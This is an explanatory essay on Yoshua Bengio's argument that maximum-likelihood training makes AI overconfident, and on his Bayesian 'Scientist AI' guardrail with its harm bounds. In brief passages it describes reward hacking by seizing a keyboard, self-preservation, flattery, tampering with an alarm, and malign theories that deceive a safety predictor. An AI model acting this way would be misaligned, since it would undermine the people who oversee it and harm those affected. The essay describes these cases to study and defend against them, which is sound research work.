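# Bengio's argument that maximum-likelihood training makes AI overconfident and unsafe

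## What Bengio argues

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, argues that the usual way of training neural networks makes them overconfident, and that this becomes dangerous when an AI has to judge whether an action is harmful. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Bengio argues that different accounts of the world can fit the same examples, and that training may leave the network with only one of them. He proposes an AI that weighs all the plausible accounts by their probability and rejects actions that could be dangerous according to some of them.

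Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI and has CAN$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in a row, and the only two theories are that the coin is fair and that it has heads on both sides. The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gives to the observed data, which is 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. Maximum-likelihood training picks the theory (in a network, the parameters) with the highest likelihood. Here it picks the two-headed coin, and so predicts heads on the next toss with certainty. Next-word prediction, the first stage in training a language model, likewise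 adjusts the parameters to make the words of the training text as probable as possible.

Bayesian inference adds a *prior*, the probability of each theory before seeing the data. Two-headed coins are rare, so that theory might get a prior of 10% and the fair coin 90%. The *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. That product is 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin, or about 53% and 47% after scaling them to add up to one. The *posterior predictive* is the average of the two theories' predictions for the next toss, weighted by their posteriors. It gives heads a probability of about 74%, whereas maximum likelihood gave 100%.

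In symbols, with H for a theory and D for the data:

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

P(answer | question, D) = Σ P(answer | question, H) × P(H | D), summed over all theories H

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from February 2024, Bengio proposes writing theories of how the world works as computer programs. A theory that takes L bits to write down gets a prior probability proportional to 2^−L, so ten extra bits make its prior 1,024 times smaller. Nobody can list all such programs or sum over them, so the proposal's success depends on how good its approximations are.

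### The argument in steps

The same post contains the fullest statement of the argument, though the last step below comes from a later paper.

1. Many theories fit the same data. Any finite set of observations leaves room for more than one explanation, and many different settings of a network's parameters fit a training set equally well.

2. Some theories stay tied even with unlimited data, if the data come only from watching and never from experiment. Suppose a control-room log records whether a switch is on and whether a pump is running. Both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each of the two mismatches makes up 5%. One theory is that the switch controls the pump, with 90% reliability. Another is that the pump controls the switch, which is really an indicator. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and these two theories have the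 same graph with the arrow reversed. They imply exactly the same four percentages, so no number of log entries can separate them. (The name for a set of graphs that observation cannot separate is a Markov equivalence class.) Now somebody turns the switch off by hand to stop the pump. If the switch controls the pump, the pump will be off with 90% probability; if not, with 50%.

3. The training objective gives no reason to keep more than one theory. Likelihood measures fit, and tied theories fit equally well. Maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning will therefore probably settle on one theory and ignore most of the others, Bengio writes, "because nothing in their training objective demands otherwise".

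4. The theory that remains may be wrong about harm. With a great many theories in the tie, training is unlikely to land on the true one, and the tied theories can disagree about actions nobody has yet tried.

5. An agent that plans with such a model will tend to find its errors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call these errors "false treasures": plans that look excellent in the model and are nothing of the kind in reality. Suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as wonderful. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting an error. An agent that searches 10,000 plans for the best-looking one will come across about ten, and one of them will probably win.

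Not every tie matters. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and its mass in pounds. A model in which the first determines the second is indistinguishable from one in which the second determines the first, and choosing the wrong one seems harmless. They also require causes to come before their effects, which removes some ties. An experiment would remove the tie in the control room. But people cannot experiment on everything (Bengio's usual example is the sun), and they often should not run the experiments that would settle a question about catastrophic harm.

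The third step needs the most scrutiny because the training objective favors neither a single theory nor a blend of all the tied theories. As Bengio acknowledges in his post, the blend fits the data as well as any one of them. Which one a network learns therefore depends on its starting parameters, its architecture and the details of the training procedure. The claim that networks usually end up with one theory is about how they behave in practice, so it has to be tested with experiments.

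### Two theories and one action

In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio illustrated the problem with a robot that faces two doors and has two equally likely theories about what lies behind them. Under the first theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. Under the second, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing in particular. A robot that adopts one theory at random has a 25% chance of causing deaths, because half the time it adopts the second theory and chooses the left door, and half of those times the theory is false. A robot that keeps both theories chooses the right door, which kills no one under either theory.

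Suppose two theories have equal posterior probability, and one puts the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm at 0.1% while the other puts it at 90%. A point estimate, which uses a single theory as if it were certainly right, gives one of those figures, depending on which theory training happened to produce. If the figure is 0.1% and the safety limit is 1%, the action goes ahead. The posterior predictive, which averages over both theories, is about 45%, far above the limit, so the action is blocked.

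But averaging is not always enough. If the dangerous theory has a posterior of only 0.5%, the average is 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 90%, or about 0.55%, and the action passes. If that theory is true, the AI has taken a 90% chance of disaster even though its Bayesian arithmetic was correct. Bengio knows about this case. The announcement of a seminar, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, includes the question of what can go wrong when the true theory is "a minority voice" in the posterior.

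The February 2024 post proposes a stricter rule, which is to reject an action if *any* plausible theory predicts major harm from it. Bengio reasons that the true theory must be among the plausible ones because it fits the data and has a reasonable length. If none of them predicts harm, the true one does not either. This rule blocks the action in the example if 0.5% counts as plausible.

That proviso matters more than the post suggests. The post's formula checks whether P(H, harm | action, context, D) exceeds a threshold for any theory H. This is the probability that H is true *and* harm follows, which for the dangerous theory is 0.5% × 90% = 0.45%. The average is the sum of these terms over all theories, so no single term can be larger than the average. With the same 1% limit, the formula therefore allows every action that averaging allows, including this one. The rule Bengio describes in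 words requires either a much lower threshold or two separate settings, one for how probable a theory must be to count and one for how much harm it may predict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies the search for "cautious but plausible hypotheses" and uses it to prove bounds on harm.

The strict rule will also block some harmless actions, which Bengio accepts. He worries much more that the approximation may have missed a plausible theory altogether, because the rule can only be applied to theories the approximation includes.

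### Two meanings of overconfidence

A forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time is overconfident in the everyday sense. Their probabilities are badly calibrated, which anyone can show by counting how often it rains after those forecasts. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't obviously cause this kind of overconfidence. A network gets its best likelihood score when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so the objective rewards good calibration on familiar cases.

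Bengio's argument is mostly about models that commit to one theory when the data cannot settle which theory is right. A model of the control room could be perfectly calibrated on every entry in the log and still predict with certainty, and wrongly, that turning the switch will stop the pump. Counting past cases would not reveal the error, because nobody in the log turned the switch by hand. Averaging over a million questions would also hide it if the theories disagree on only a handful of them.

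Bengio and colleagues made this distinction explicit in 2026. They define a property called epistemic caution, which requires more than average calibration. For a small number ρ, such as 0.1, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 (95%) where the exact posterior gives less than 1 − ρ (90%), or below ρ/2 (5%) where the posterior gives more than ρ (10%). A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of such questions shrinks to zero as training goes on. The point estimate of 0.1% in the example above fails this test, because the posterior predictive was 45%. The test compares the predictor with the posterior, not with the truth, so a predictor can meet the definition and still be wrong about the world. It also follows that good calibration on exam questions, which researchers can measure in a language model, is rather weak evidence about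 commitment.

### The separate charge against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. Bengio argues that it causes the same overconfidence, since a network can settle on one way of earning reward just as it can settle on one explanation. He also argues that reward gives a system goals, including goals nobody wanted. In the December 2023 talk, he gave the example of an AI that gets its reward when a human presses a key. Seizing the keyboard earns more reward than doing the task, and from then on the AI does best if no human can interfere. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces flattery to training on human approval, and self-preservation to the fact that staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

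The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. By that definition, a classifier trained to maximize log-likelihood (equivalent to maximizing likelihood) has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one of its classes does have a preference. A language model trained only to match human text has no goal either, though a user can make it act like an agent by writing a goal into the prompt. The 2026 post is more critical of imitation. It argues that people wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that reproduces their patterns also reproduces those goals. The two positions are compatible because a training objective can favor no outcome even when the people whose text the model imitates do. Still, "maximum likelihood is unsafe" can mean that it makes models overconfident or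 that it makes them copy human drives, and evidence for one claim doesn't support the other.

The 2025 paper also excludes some "entropy-regularized" objectives from its criticism of overconfidence. These objectives add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Ordinary reward maximization may stop at any one good solution, while reward matching, which the paper recommends, aims to produce every good solution in proportion to its reward. The criticism therefore applies to objectives that give the same score whether a model keeps one good explanation or several, and a training method can avoid it without being strictly Bayesian.

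### How the claim developed

Bengio added the argument against maximum likelihood to *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 post on his website, some time after it was first published. In the added section, on quantitative safety guarantees, he writes that networks trained with maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning "could implicitly rely" on a single theory and are therefore not safe. In the original text, published on 7 May 2023, he recommended averaging over theories as the rational way to handle uncertainty, and based his case for safety on the AI having no goals and taking no actions.

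The earliest firmly dated statement of this argument seems to be Bengio's December 2023 talk, where he said that a model might have picked the wrong theory and be confidently wrong, as language models already were. By February 2024 he had strengthened the claim, saying that networks were "likely" to pick one theory. Section 3.3.4 of the 2025 paper describes overconfident predictions as "common" with ordinary training, but the supporting argument is no stronger than before: a learner that puts all its belief in one explanation is "just as well off" as one that does not. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues instead names unintended goals as the root of the danger and treats overconfidence as one of the failures the design has to prevent.

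### Scientist AI in outline

Bengio calls the proposed alternative Scientist AI. He and his colleagues described it in 2025 as having two parts. A world model generates causal theories, each with a frequency that approximates its posterior probability. An inference machine then estimates the probability of a possible answer to a question by approximating the average over those theories. It keeps no memory between questions and outputs only probabilities, which is meant to make it less likely to have goals.

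The design also separates "X is true" from "somebody wrote X". If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, the system learns that somebody wrote it and separately estimates the probability that it is true. An ordinary language model, even a well-calibrated one, estimates only how likely people are to write something.

One use of the system is as a guardrail on another AI. It considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. It thus treats an ambiguous instruction the same way it treats ambiguous data. Bengio and his co-authors would fine-tune existing language models in the short term, but in the long term they want to train the whole system from scratch so that it does not start out as an imitation of people.

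The 2026 version keeps the guardrail but compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior. They write that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognize a given hazard. This leaves open the case where a true theory has a posterior of 0.5%.

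## Mathematical results on bounding harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which first appeared in 2024, Bengio and colleagues look for an upper limit on the harm that the true theory predicts, even when that theory's posterior probability is as low as 0.5%. The AI must be able to calculate this limit without knowing which theory is true.

The results assume a countable list of theories (possibly infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered), a prior over the list, and a stream of observations that follows one of the theories, the true one. Each theory also gives a probability of harm, treated as a yes-or-no variable, for any action in any context. Developers need some process that produces evidence about harm, though they do not have to define harm in a formula. The paper leaves that process to future work.

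The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following the most alarmed member is safe, but it lets a single wrongly alarmed member veto everything. The mathematics concerns how far the AI can discount such members without also discounting the one who is right.

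### Independent data

In the easiest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero, and no two theories give the observations identical probabilities, the true theory's posterior converges to 100%.

Once the true theory has the highest posterior on the list, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm for a proposed action gives an upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts. If it predicted less harm than the true theory, its posterior and predicted harm would both be lower, so its product could not be the largest.

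The result for independent data doesn't specify how much data this takes. A bigger problem for Bengio's argument is that the result applies only when no two theories agree about all observations, which excludes permanent ties like the one in the control room. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts a 90% chance of harm, while a tied rival has a posterior of 90% and predicts a 20% chance. More data will never change those posteriors. Multiplying each posterior by the predicted chance of harm gives 9% for the true theory and 18% for the rival, so the rule picks the rival and reports a risk of 20%.

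### Data that depend on the past

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and they drop the condition that theories must differ. The posterior may then never converge to the true theory, but the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. For any number δ between 0 and 1, the chance that it ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ.

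To see why, suppose a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 80%. Each head multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the true theory's, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1, and the rival's relative weight is not expected to grow on the next toss. The average multiplier cannot exceed 1 for any rival, because a rival's probabilities cannot add up to more than one.

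It follows that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. The paper compares this quantity to a stock price. If the stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, a buyer could wait for that moment, sell, and make money on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So if the true theory has a prior of 1%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.05%.

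No better guarantee holds in general. The paper's counterexample uses two theories that differ only in the probability they assign to the first observation, which is δ under the true theory and 1 under its rival. If that observation occurs and the true theory has a small prior, its posterior probability falls to about δ times that prior. It stays there because the two theories make the same predictions about everything afterwards.

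### The weak bound and the tighter bound

The paper's weak bound (Proposition 4.3) uses this floor directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions:

true harm ≤ largest value of (posterior × predicted harm) over all theories ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

The list includes the true theory, so the largest product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's product. The true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior, so dividing the largest product by δ times that prior gives an upper bound on the harm the true theory predicts.

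The division can loosen the bound considerably. If the true theory's prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the divisor is 0.0005. For a theory with a 1% posterior that predicts a 5% chance of harm, the product of the two is also 0.0005. This pushes the bound to 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To certify that an action has less than a 1% chance of causing harm, the AI would need every theory's product to be below five in a million, so a theory with a 1% posterior would have to put the chance of harm below 0.05%.

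The tighter bound (Proposition 4.5) avoids the division. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set forever. The true harm is then no greater than the highest harm predicted by any theory in the set.

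This gives the strict rule from Bengio's blog post the two separate settings it needed. One setting, α, determines how plausible a theory must be to count, and the other limits how much harm it may predict. With α at 0.0004, the dangerous theory with a posterior of 0.5% stays in the set, so the bound is at least 90% and the guardrail blocks the action.

Lowering α makes the method more cautious, because it admits more theories and any one of them can stop an action. The paper acknowledges that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. One suggested remedy is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior. Finding the set of admitted theories is also much harder than approximating the posterior, as the paper notes.

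### Epistemic caution and the 2026 theorem

These bounds assume the posterior is known. The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* covers training a network to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior. This would fix the weakness Bengio sees in maximum likelihood, because a network that commits to one of several tied theories would score worse than one that keeps them all in the right proportions. But training is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

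Proposition 4.14, the paper's result on overconfidence, states that the trained predictor will have epistemic caution, meaning that the share of questions on which it is confident and the posterior is not will shrink to zero. The two-sentence proof relies on Assumption 4.13, which states that as training goes on, the predictor's answers come ever closer to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives in use.

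At ρ = 0.1, any answer that fails the test is more than five percentage points away from the posterior. So once the predictor is within five points of the posterior on nearly all questions, it can fail only rarely. The proposition is correct, but it nearly restates its assumption, since a predictor that matches the posterior cannot be more confident than the posterior. The proof does not address the main question, which is whether training converges.

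Rare failures can also be harmful. The paper acknowledges that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. An agent that searches thousands of plans for the best-looking one may end up asking exactly those questions. The formal assumption covers all questions that arise in use, including the agent's, which makes it much harder to satisfy. The paper leaves adversarial questions out of scope.

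Its main safety theorem (5.26) concerns hidden goals instead. The fear is that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, so that a harmful plan gets past the guardrail again and again. The authors sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Then:

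probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof only requires adding over the bands, and the harder part is arguing that R and C are both small. For C, the authors argue that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it toward dangerous ones. For R, they describe a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

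The authors say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But Bengio originally warned about a failure in which errors are strongly correlated. A network that has learned one wrong theory of mental health could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The authors expect such systematic errors to be rare because the objective penalizes answers that are inconsistent with one another. However, a wrong theory that fits the data as well as the true one need not produce inconsistent answers.

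The theorem also doesn't cover harm from unintended, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety against the posterior, so a predictor can count as safe even if it shares the posterior's mistakes about the chatbot.

### When the true theory is missing

The harm bounds require the true theory to be among the theories considered, and the 2026 paper also requires at least one correct causal model. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumption of a correct model almost never holds in practice.

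If a Bayesian's list of models lacks the true one, then under standard conditions the posterior settles on the wrong model with the highest average log-likelihood, which is also the one maximum likelihood selects. With enough data, the Bayesian can therefore become as committed to a single wrong theory as the networks Bengio criticizes. The posterior's stated margins of error also become unreliable. More data generally does not fix this misspecification, though it does reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior.

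The appendix of the oracle paper gives the example of a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories: that the coin favors heads, and that it favors tails by the same margin. If the theories put heads at 80% and 20%, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a split of 55 to 45 or wider more than a third of the time. A lead of ten gives odds of 4^10, about a million to one, in favor of a theory that is no better than its rival. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

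*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses the same kind of choice between two equally bad models. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, the posterior finds the better theory, 80%, but needs considerably more data than if 80% were correct. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a worse case, a classification problem in which the posterior never converges to the best available model, even though that model starts with a substantial prior.

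One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the million-to-one odds in the coin example shrink to four to one. But a fixed power only delays the problem in this example, because after enough tosses the lead will be large enough to make the odds extreme again.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that considering all explanations "prevents overconfident predictions". These results show that the claim depends on what "all" includes. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that their theories can be programs of any length, and that every known scientific model can be written as a program. That is a good reason to expect the true theory, or an equivalent one, to be among those considered. But a long program has a tiny prior, and both harm bounds depend on the true theory's prior.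 A true theory of just 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would have a prior of roughly 8 × 10^−31. With δ at 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10^−32, and at that level a great many absurd theories could each block an action.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the oracle paper, calls the guarantee circular. It argues that to know the list contains the truth, developers would have to verify that the AI's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem they wanted the bound to solve. This seems too strong, because an enormous list can contain the truth without anyone knowing where, and that is a much weaker requirement than having a good model of the world. The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of α. To choose α safely, developers need a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which means knowing roughly how complicated the truth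 is, and the oracle paper gives them no way to find out. The note presents the gap as work still to do, not as a refutation of the program.

### What the model means by harm

The bounds also apply only to the variable called "harm", which may not match what people mean by the word. Suppose an AI learns about harm from a factory log in which an alarm sounded during every dangerous leak and at no other time. The definitions "there is a leak" and "the alarm sounds" fit this log equally well, but they give different results for a plan that disconnects the alarm and then opens a valve, causing a leak. An AI that has learned the second definition will rate the plan as safe, though its probabilities about alarms may be perfectly calibrated.

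This is an example of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. The problem is how to make an AI report what it has learned about the world when training can check only what people observe or say. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that carefully calibrated inference "does not prevent an AI from exhibiting deception and bias".

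The oracle paper offers a partial answer. As long as the alarm works, both meanings fit the data equally well, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. If α is small enough, both stay in the set. The tighter bound can then block the first attempt to tamper with the alarm, provided the correct meaning counts tampering as harm. It has to block that first attempt, because an unrecorded leak would count as evidence for the wrong meaning.

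But a set broad enough to contain the right meaning of harm will also contain many others. One might be that harm is anything people would fail to understand. A guardrail that used this meaning would block much of what makes a very capable AI useful, and removing the meaning from the set requires a way to tell good meanings from bad ones.

Bengio and colleagues rely more on language in their 2026 work. Their system has to state its explanations as sentences, and it uses the same words for a claim somebody made and for the possibility that the claim is true. They expect a sentence such as "there is a leak" to keep its ordinary meaning because it has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and conflicting reports simultaneously. They present this as an assumption to test and acknowledge that a network could still hold knowledge it cannot express in words. They also do not say how to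 choose the harmful event. They write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

### Theories that contain schemers

One objection to a prior that favors short programs is that it may be "malign". A short program can describe a simple universe, and that universe might contain intelligent beings. They might work out that someone elsewhere is using short programs to make predictions, and arrange for their universe to produce the right data until a false prediction would serve their purposes. The program would have a perfect record until then, and the prior would include it automatically because it includes every program.

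How much a treacherous theory affects the average prediction depends on the length of its program. If it fits the data as well as the true theory, it hardly affects the average when its program is ten bits longer, but it outweighs the true theory by 1,024 to 1 when its program is ten bits shorter. In the shorter case, if these are the only two theories left and the true one predicts a 90% chance of harm while the treacherous one predicts none, the average is about 0.09%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit allows the action.

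The tighter bound from the oracle paper is more reliable here, because one theory's false prediction of safety cannot offset another theory's prediction of harm. The true theory's posterior in this example is about 0.1%, so an α of 0.0004 keeps that theory in the set and the guardrail blocks the action. The 2026 guardrail lacks this protection because it uses the averaged estimate.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If such a model came to dominate, they argue, people could discover it by asking the system for its explanations. It would also raise the estimate of harm, because it would predict the damage the agent does. They also expect that, under a broad and neutral prior, mechanisms able to sustain a difficult harmful plan take up only a small part of the space of theories. The reply works when the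 theory correctly forecasts what the malicious agent will do. In the malign case the forecast itself is deceptive, so the posterior underestimates the harm, and a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would still pass the test of epistemic caution.

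## Experiments with Bayesian methods, and whether they scale

The harm bounds assume that the AI has the exact posterior. Experiments can show how well a guardrail works with the exact posterior, and what goes wrong when researchers have to approximate it.

### A simulation with an exact posterior

In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chooses among ten actions, up to 25 times. Each action has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the game has one hidden list of the same length. An action earns, on average, one point for every position where both lists have a one. A theory is a guess at the hidden list, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game "explodes" and the agent dies. The limit is about what the best action earns on average,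 so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to kill the agent.

Each guardrail forbids actions whose estimated risk of explosion is above a threshold. The "cheating" guardrail estimates this risk using the true theory, another uses the posterior predictive, and two use the paper's bounds. Over 10,000 games with a low threshold, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths and the posterior predictive guardrail allowed none. With a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of dying. The posterior predictive guardrail also let the agent die often at higher thresholds, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

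In this game, the performance of the guardrail built on the tighter bound depended heavily on α, which sets how plausible a theory must be to count. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. The guardrail built on the result for independent data was about as cautious. With α in the middle of its range, the tighter bound did about as well as plain averaging, and sometimes worse on both deaths and reward.

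With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. This case bears most directly on Bengio's argument because the guardrail then relies on a point estimate. The second-ranked theory can never hold more than half of the combined posterior of the top two, so once α is above 0.5 the guardrail uses only the most probable theory. In a separate test, large values of α usually led to underestimates of the risk for actions that had a 50% chance of exploding.

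The theorem gives little help at practical settings of α. The true theory's prior is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The game also favors Bayesian methods, since the true theory is always on the list and everyone agrees on what counts as an explosion.

### Averages over network weights

For real neural networks, researchers usually treat each setting of the weights as a theory. Nobody can sum over all settings of millions of weights. One approximation is to sample settings in proportion to their posterior probability. A cruder one is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points and average their answers.

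More faithful sampling does not always help. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. They compared the resulting Bayesian average with an ensemble of ten networks and with a single network trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty on large weights. The networks learned to recognize handwritten digits or objects in small photographs, and were then tested on images with added noise, blur, fog and other changes.

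The paper sets out to explain an earlier experiment in which the Bayesian average beat the single network by more than five percentage points on ordinary photographs. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average got 44% right and the single network 69%. In the new experiments on digits, adding fog or changing the brightness reduced one version of the Bayesian average to random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

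The problem comes from pixels that never vary in the training data, such as the corners of the digit images, which are always black and stored as zero. A network multiplies its weight on a corner pixel by zero, so the training data provide no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random weight there. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, these random weights corrupt the prediction. The single network avoids this because the penalty on large weights has pushed the unused weight to zero. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever some fixed linear combination of the inputs stays constant throughout the training data.

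This is awkward for Bengio's argument because it is the kind of case he describes, in which many settings fit the data equally well, and the Bayesian average includes them all while ordinary training picks one. Here, ordinary training systematically picks the setting that ignores the corner, which happens to be right. When the data can't distinguish between settings, the quality of the average depends on the prior, and the standard prior was a bad one in this case. Izmailov and colleagues designed a better prior that keeps such weights small. It made the Bayesian average competitive with the ensemble, though the average still did worse than the single network on images with altered contrast.

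Calibration matters as well as accuracy, because a system that is often wrong but reports low confidence would not worry Bengio much. The small Bayesian networks were better calibrated than the single network on average, but much worse calibrated than ensembles under heavy corruption. With pixelation or one kind of noise at full strength, they were worse than even the single network. The result is consistent with averaging reducing overconfidence, but it refutes the idea that a more accurate posterior must reduce it more.

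### What later work changes

The most useful recent comparison uses naturally occurring differences between training and test data. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize sleep stages in recordings from mice. They then tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on five other groups of animals that differed in genotype, laboratory or species (one group was rats).

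| Network design | Test data | Single network | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Familiar | 89.7 | 91.7 |
| U-Sleep | Shifted | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| CNN-GRU | Familiar | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| CNN-GRU | Shifted | 77.1 | 79.7 |

The scores, out of 100, measure how well the networks labeled the sleep stages. Averaging helped a little on familiar data and more on shifted data. The ensemble's probabilities also improved, and for U-Sleep on shifted data their average squared error fell by a third. Uniformly lowering the single network's confidence achieved almost none of this. That is fairly good evidence for Bengio's general point, since the gain came from combining different solutions. However, some methods became underconfident, one changed nothing, and four of the five shifted groups had only four to eight recordings each.

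Methods that combined independently trained networks did best overall, which leaves open whether modeling the posterior more closely adds anything. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared plain ensembles with ensembles whose members were themselves Bayesian. When the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones did better on familiar data but worse out of distribution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents a method that makes predictions less certain for inputs far from the training data. The method learns this from artificial shifts built from small random samples of the training data. These shifts may be nothing like the shift involved in an unprecedented action.

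Researchers disagree about how much computation sampling requires. The earlier study behind the pixelation result, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), ran its sampling on hundreds of specialized chips. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling no longer requires so much computation and now takes about as long as ordinary training, once training has supplied a good starting point. They collect results for models with between 11 million and 218 million sampled weights. The largest is a version of the language model Llama 3, with 218 million of its 8 billion weights sampled. It got much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (0.95 against 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) and slightly worse at predicting English text.

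Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, is less optimistic and writes that the trade-off between compute and quality still prevents wide use. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train and run as a single network. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), adding networks beyond five brings diminishing returns.

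### Would an ensemble do as well?

If ensembles work this well, Bengio may not need anything more elaborate. Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this in *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*. A skeptic argued that training a network from a random start is much like drawing one sample from the posterior, so an ensemble is already a small Bayesian approximation. The skeptic added that a fuller posterior would help only by revealing theories too improbable to turn up in the ensemble, and an AI that stopped for every such theory would never act. Another participant replied that a usable posterior would let people choose how improbable a theory must be before the AI ignores it, and vary that threshold with the stakes.

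A simple calculation supports the reply, at least for rare theories. If the skeptic is right that each network is a random draw from the posterior, ten networks have a 95% chance of missing a theory with a posterior of 0.5%, and a 95% chance of including it would require about 600. If that theory correctly predicts that an action would be catastrophic, an ensemble of practical size will probably rate the action as safe. The skeptic accepted that an ensemble of N networks provides little information about probabilities below 1/N, but expected other problems to matter first, such as theories that predict harm whenever people would be confused.

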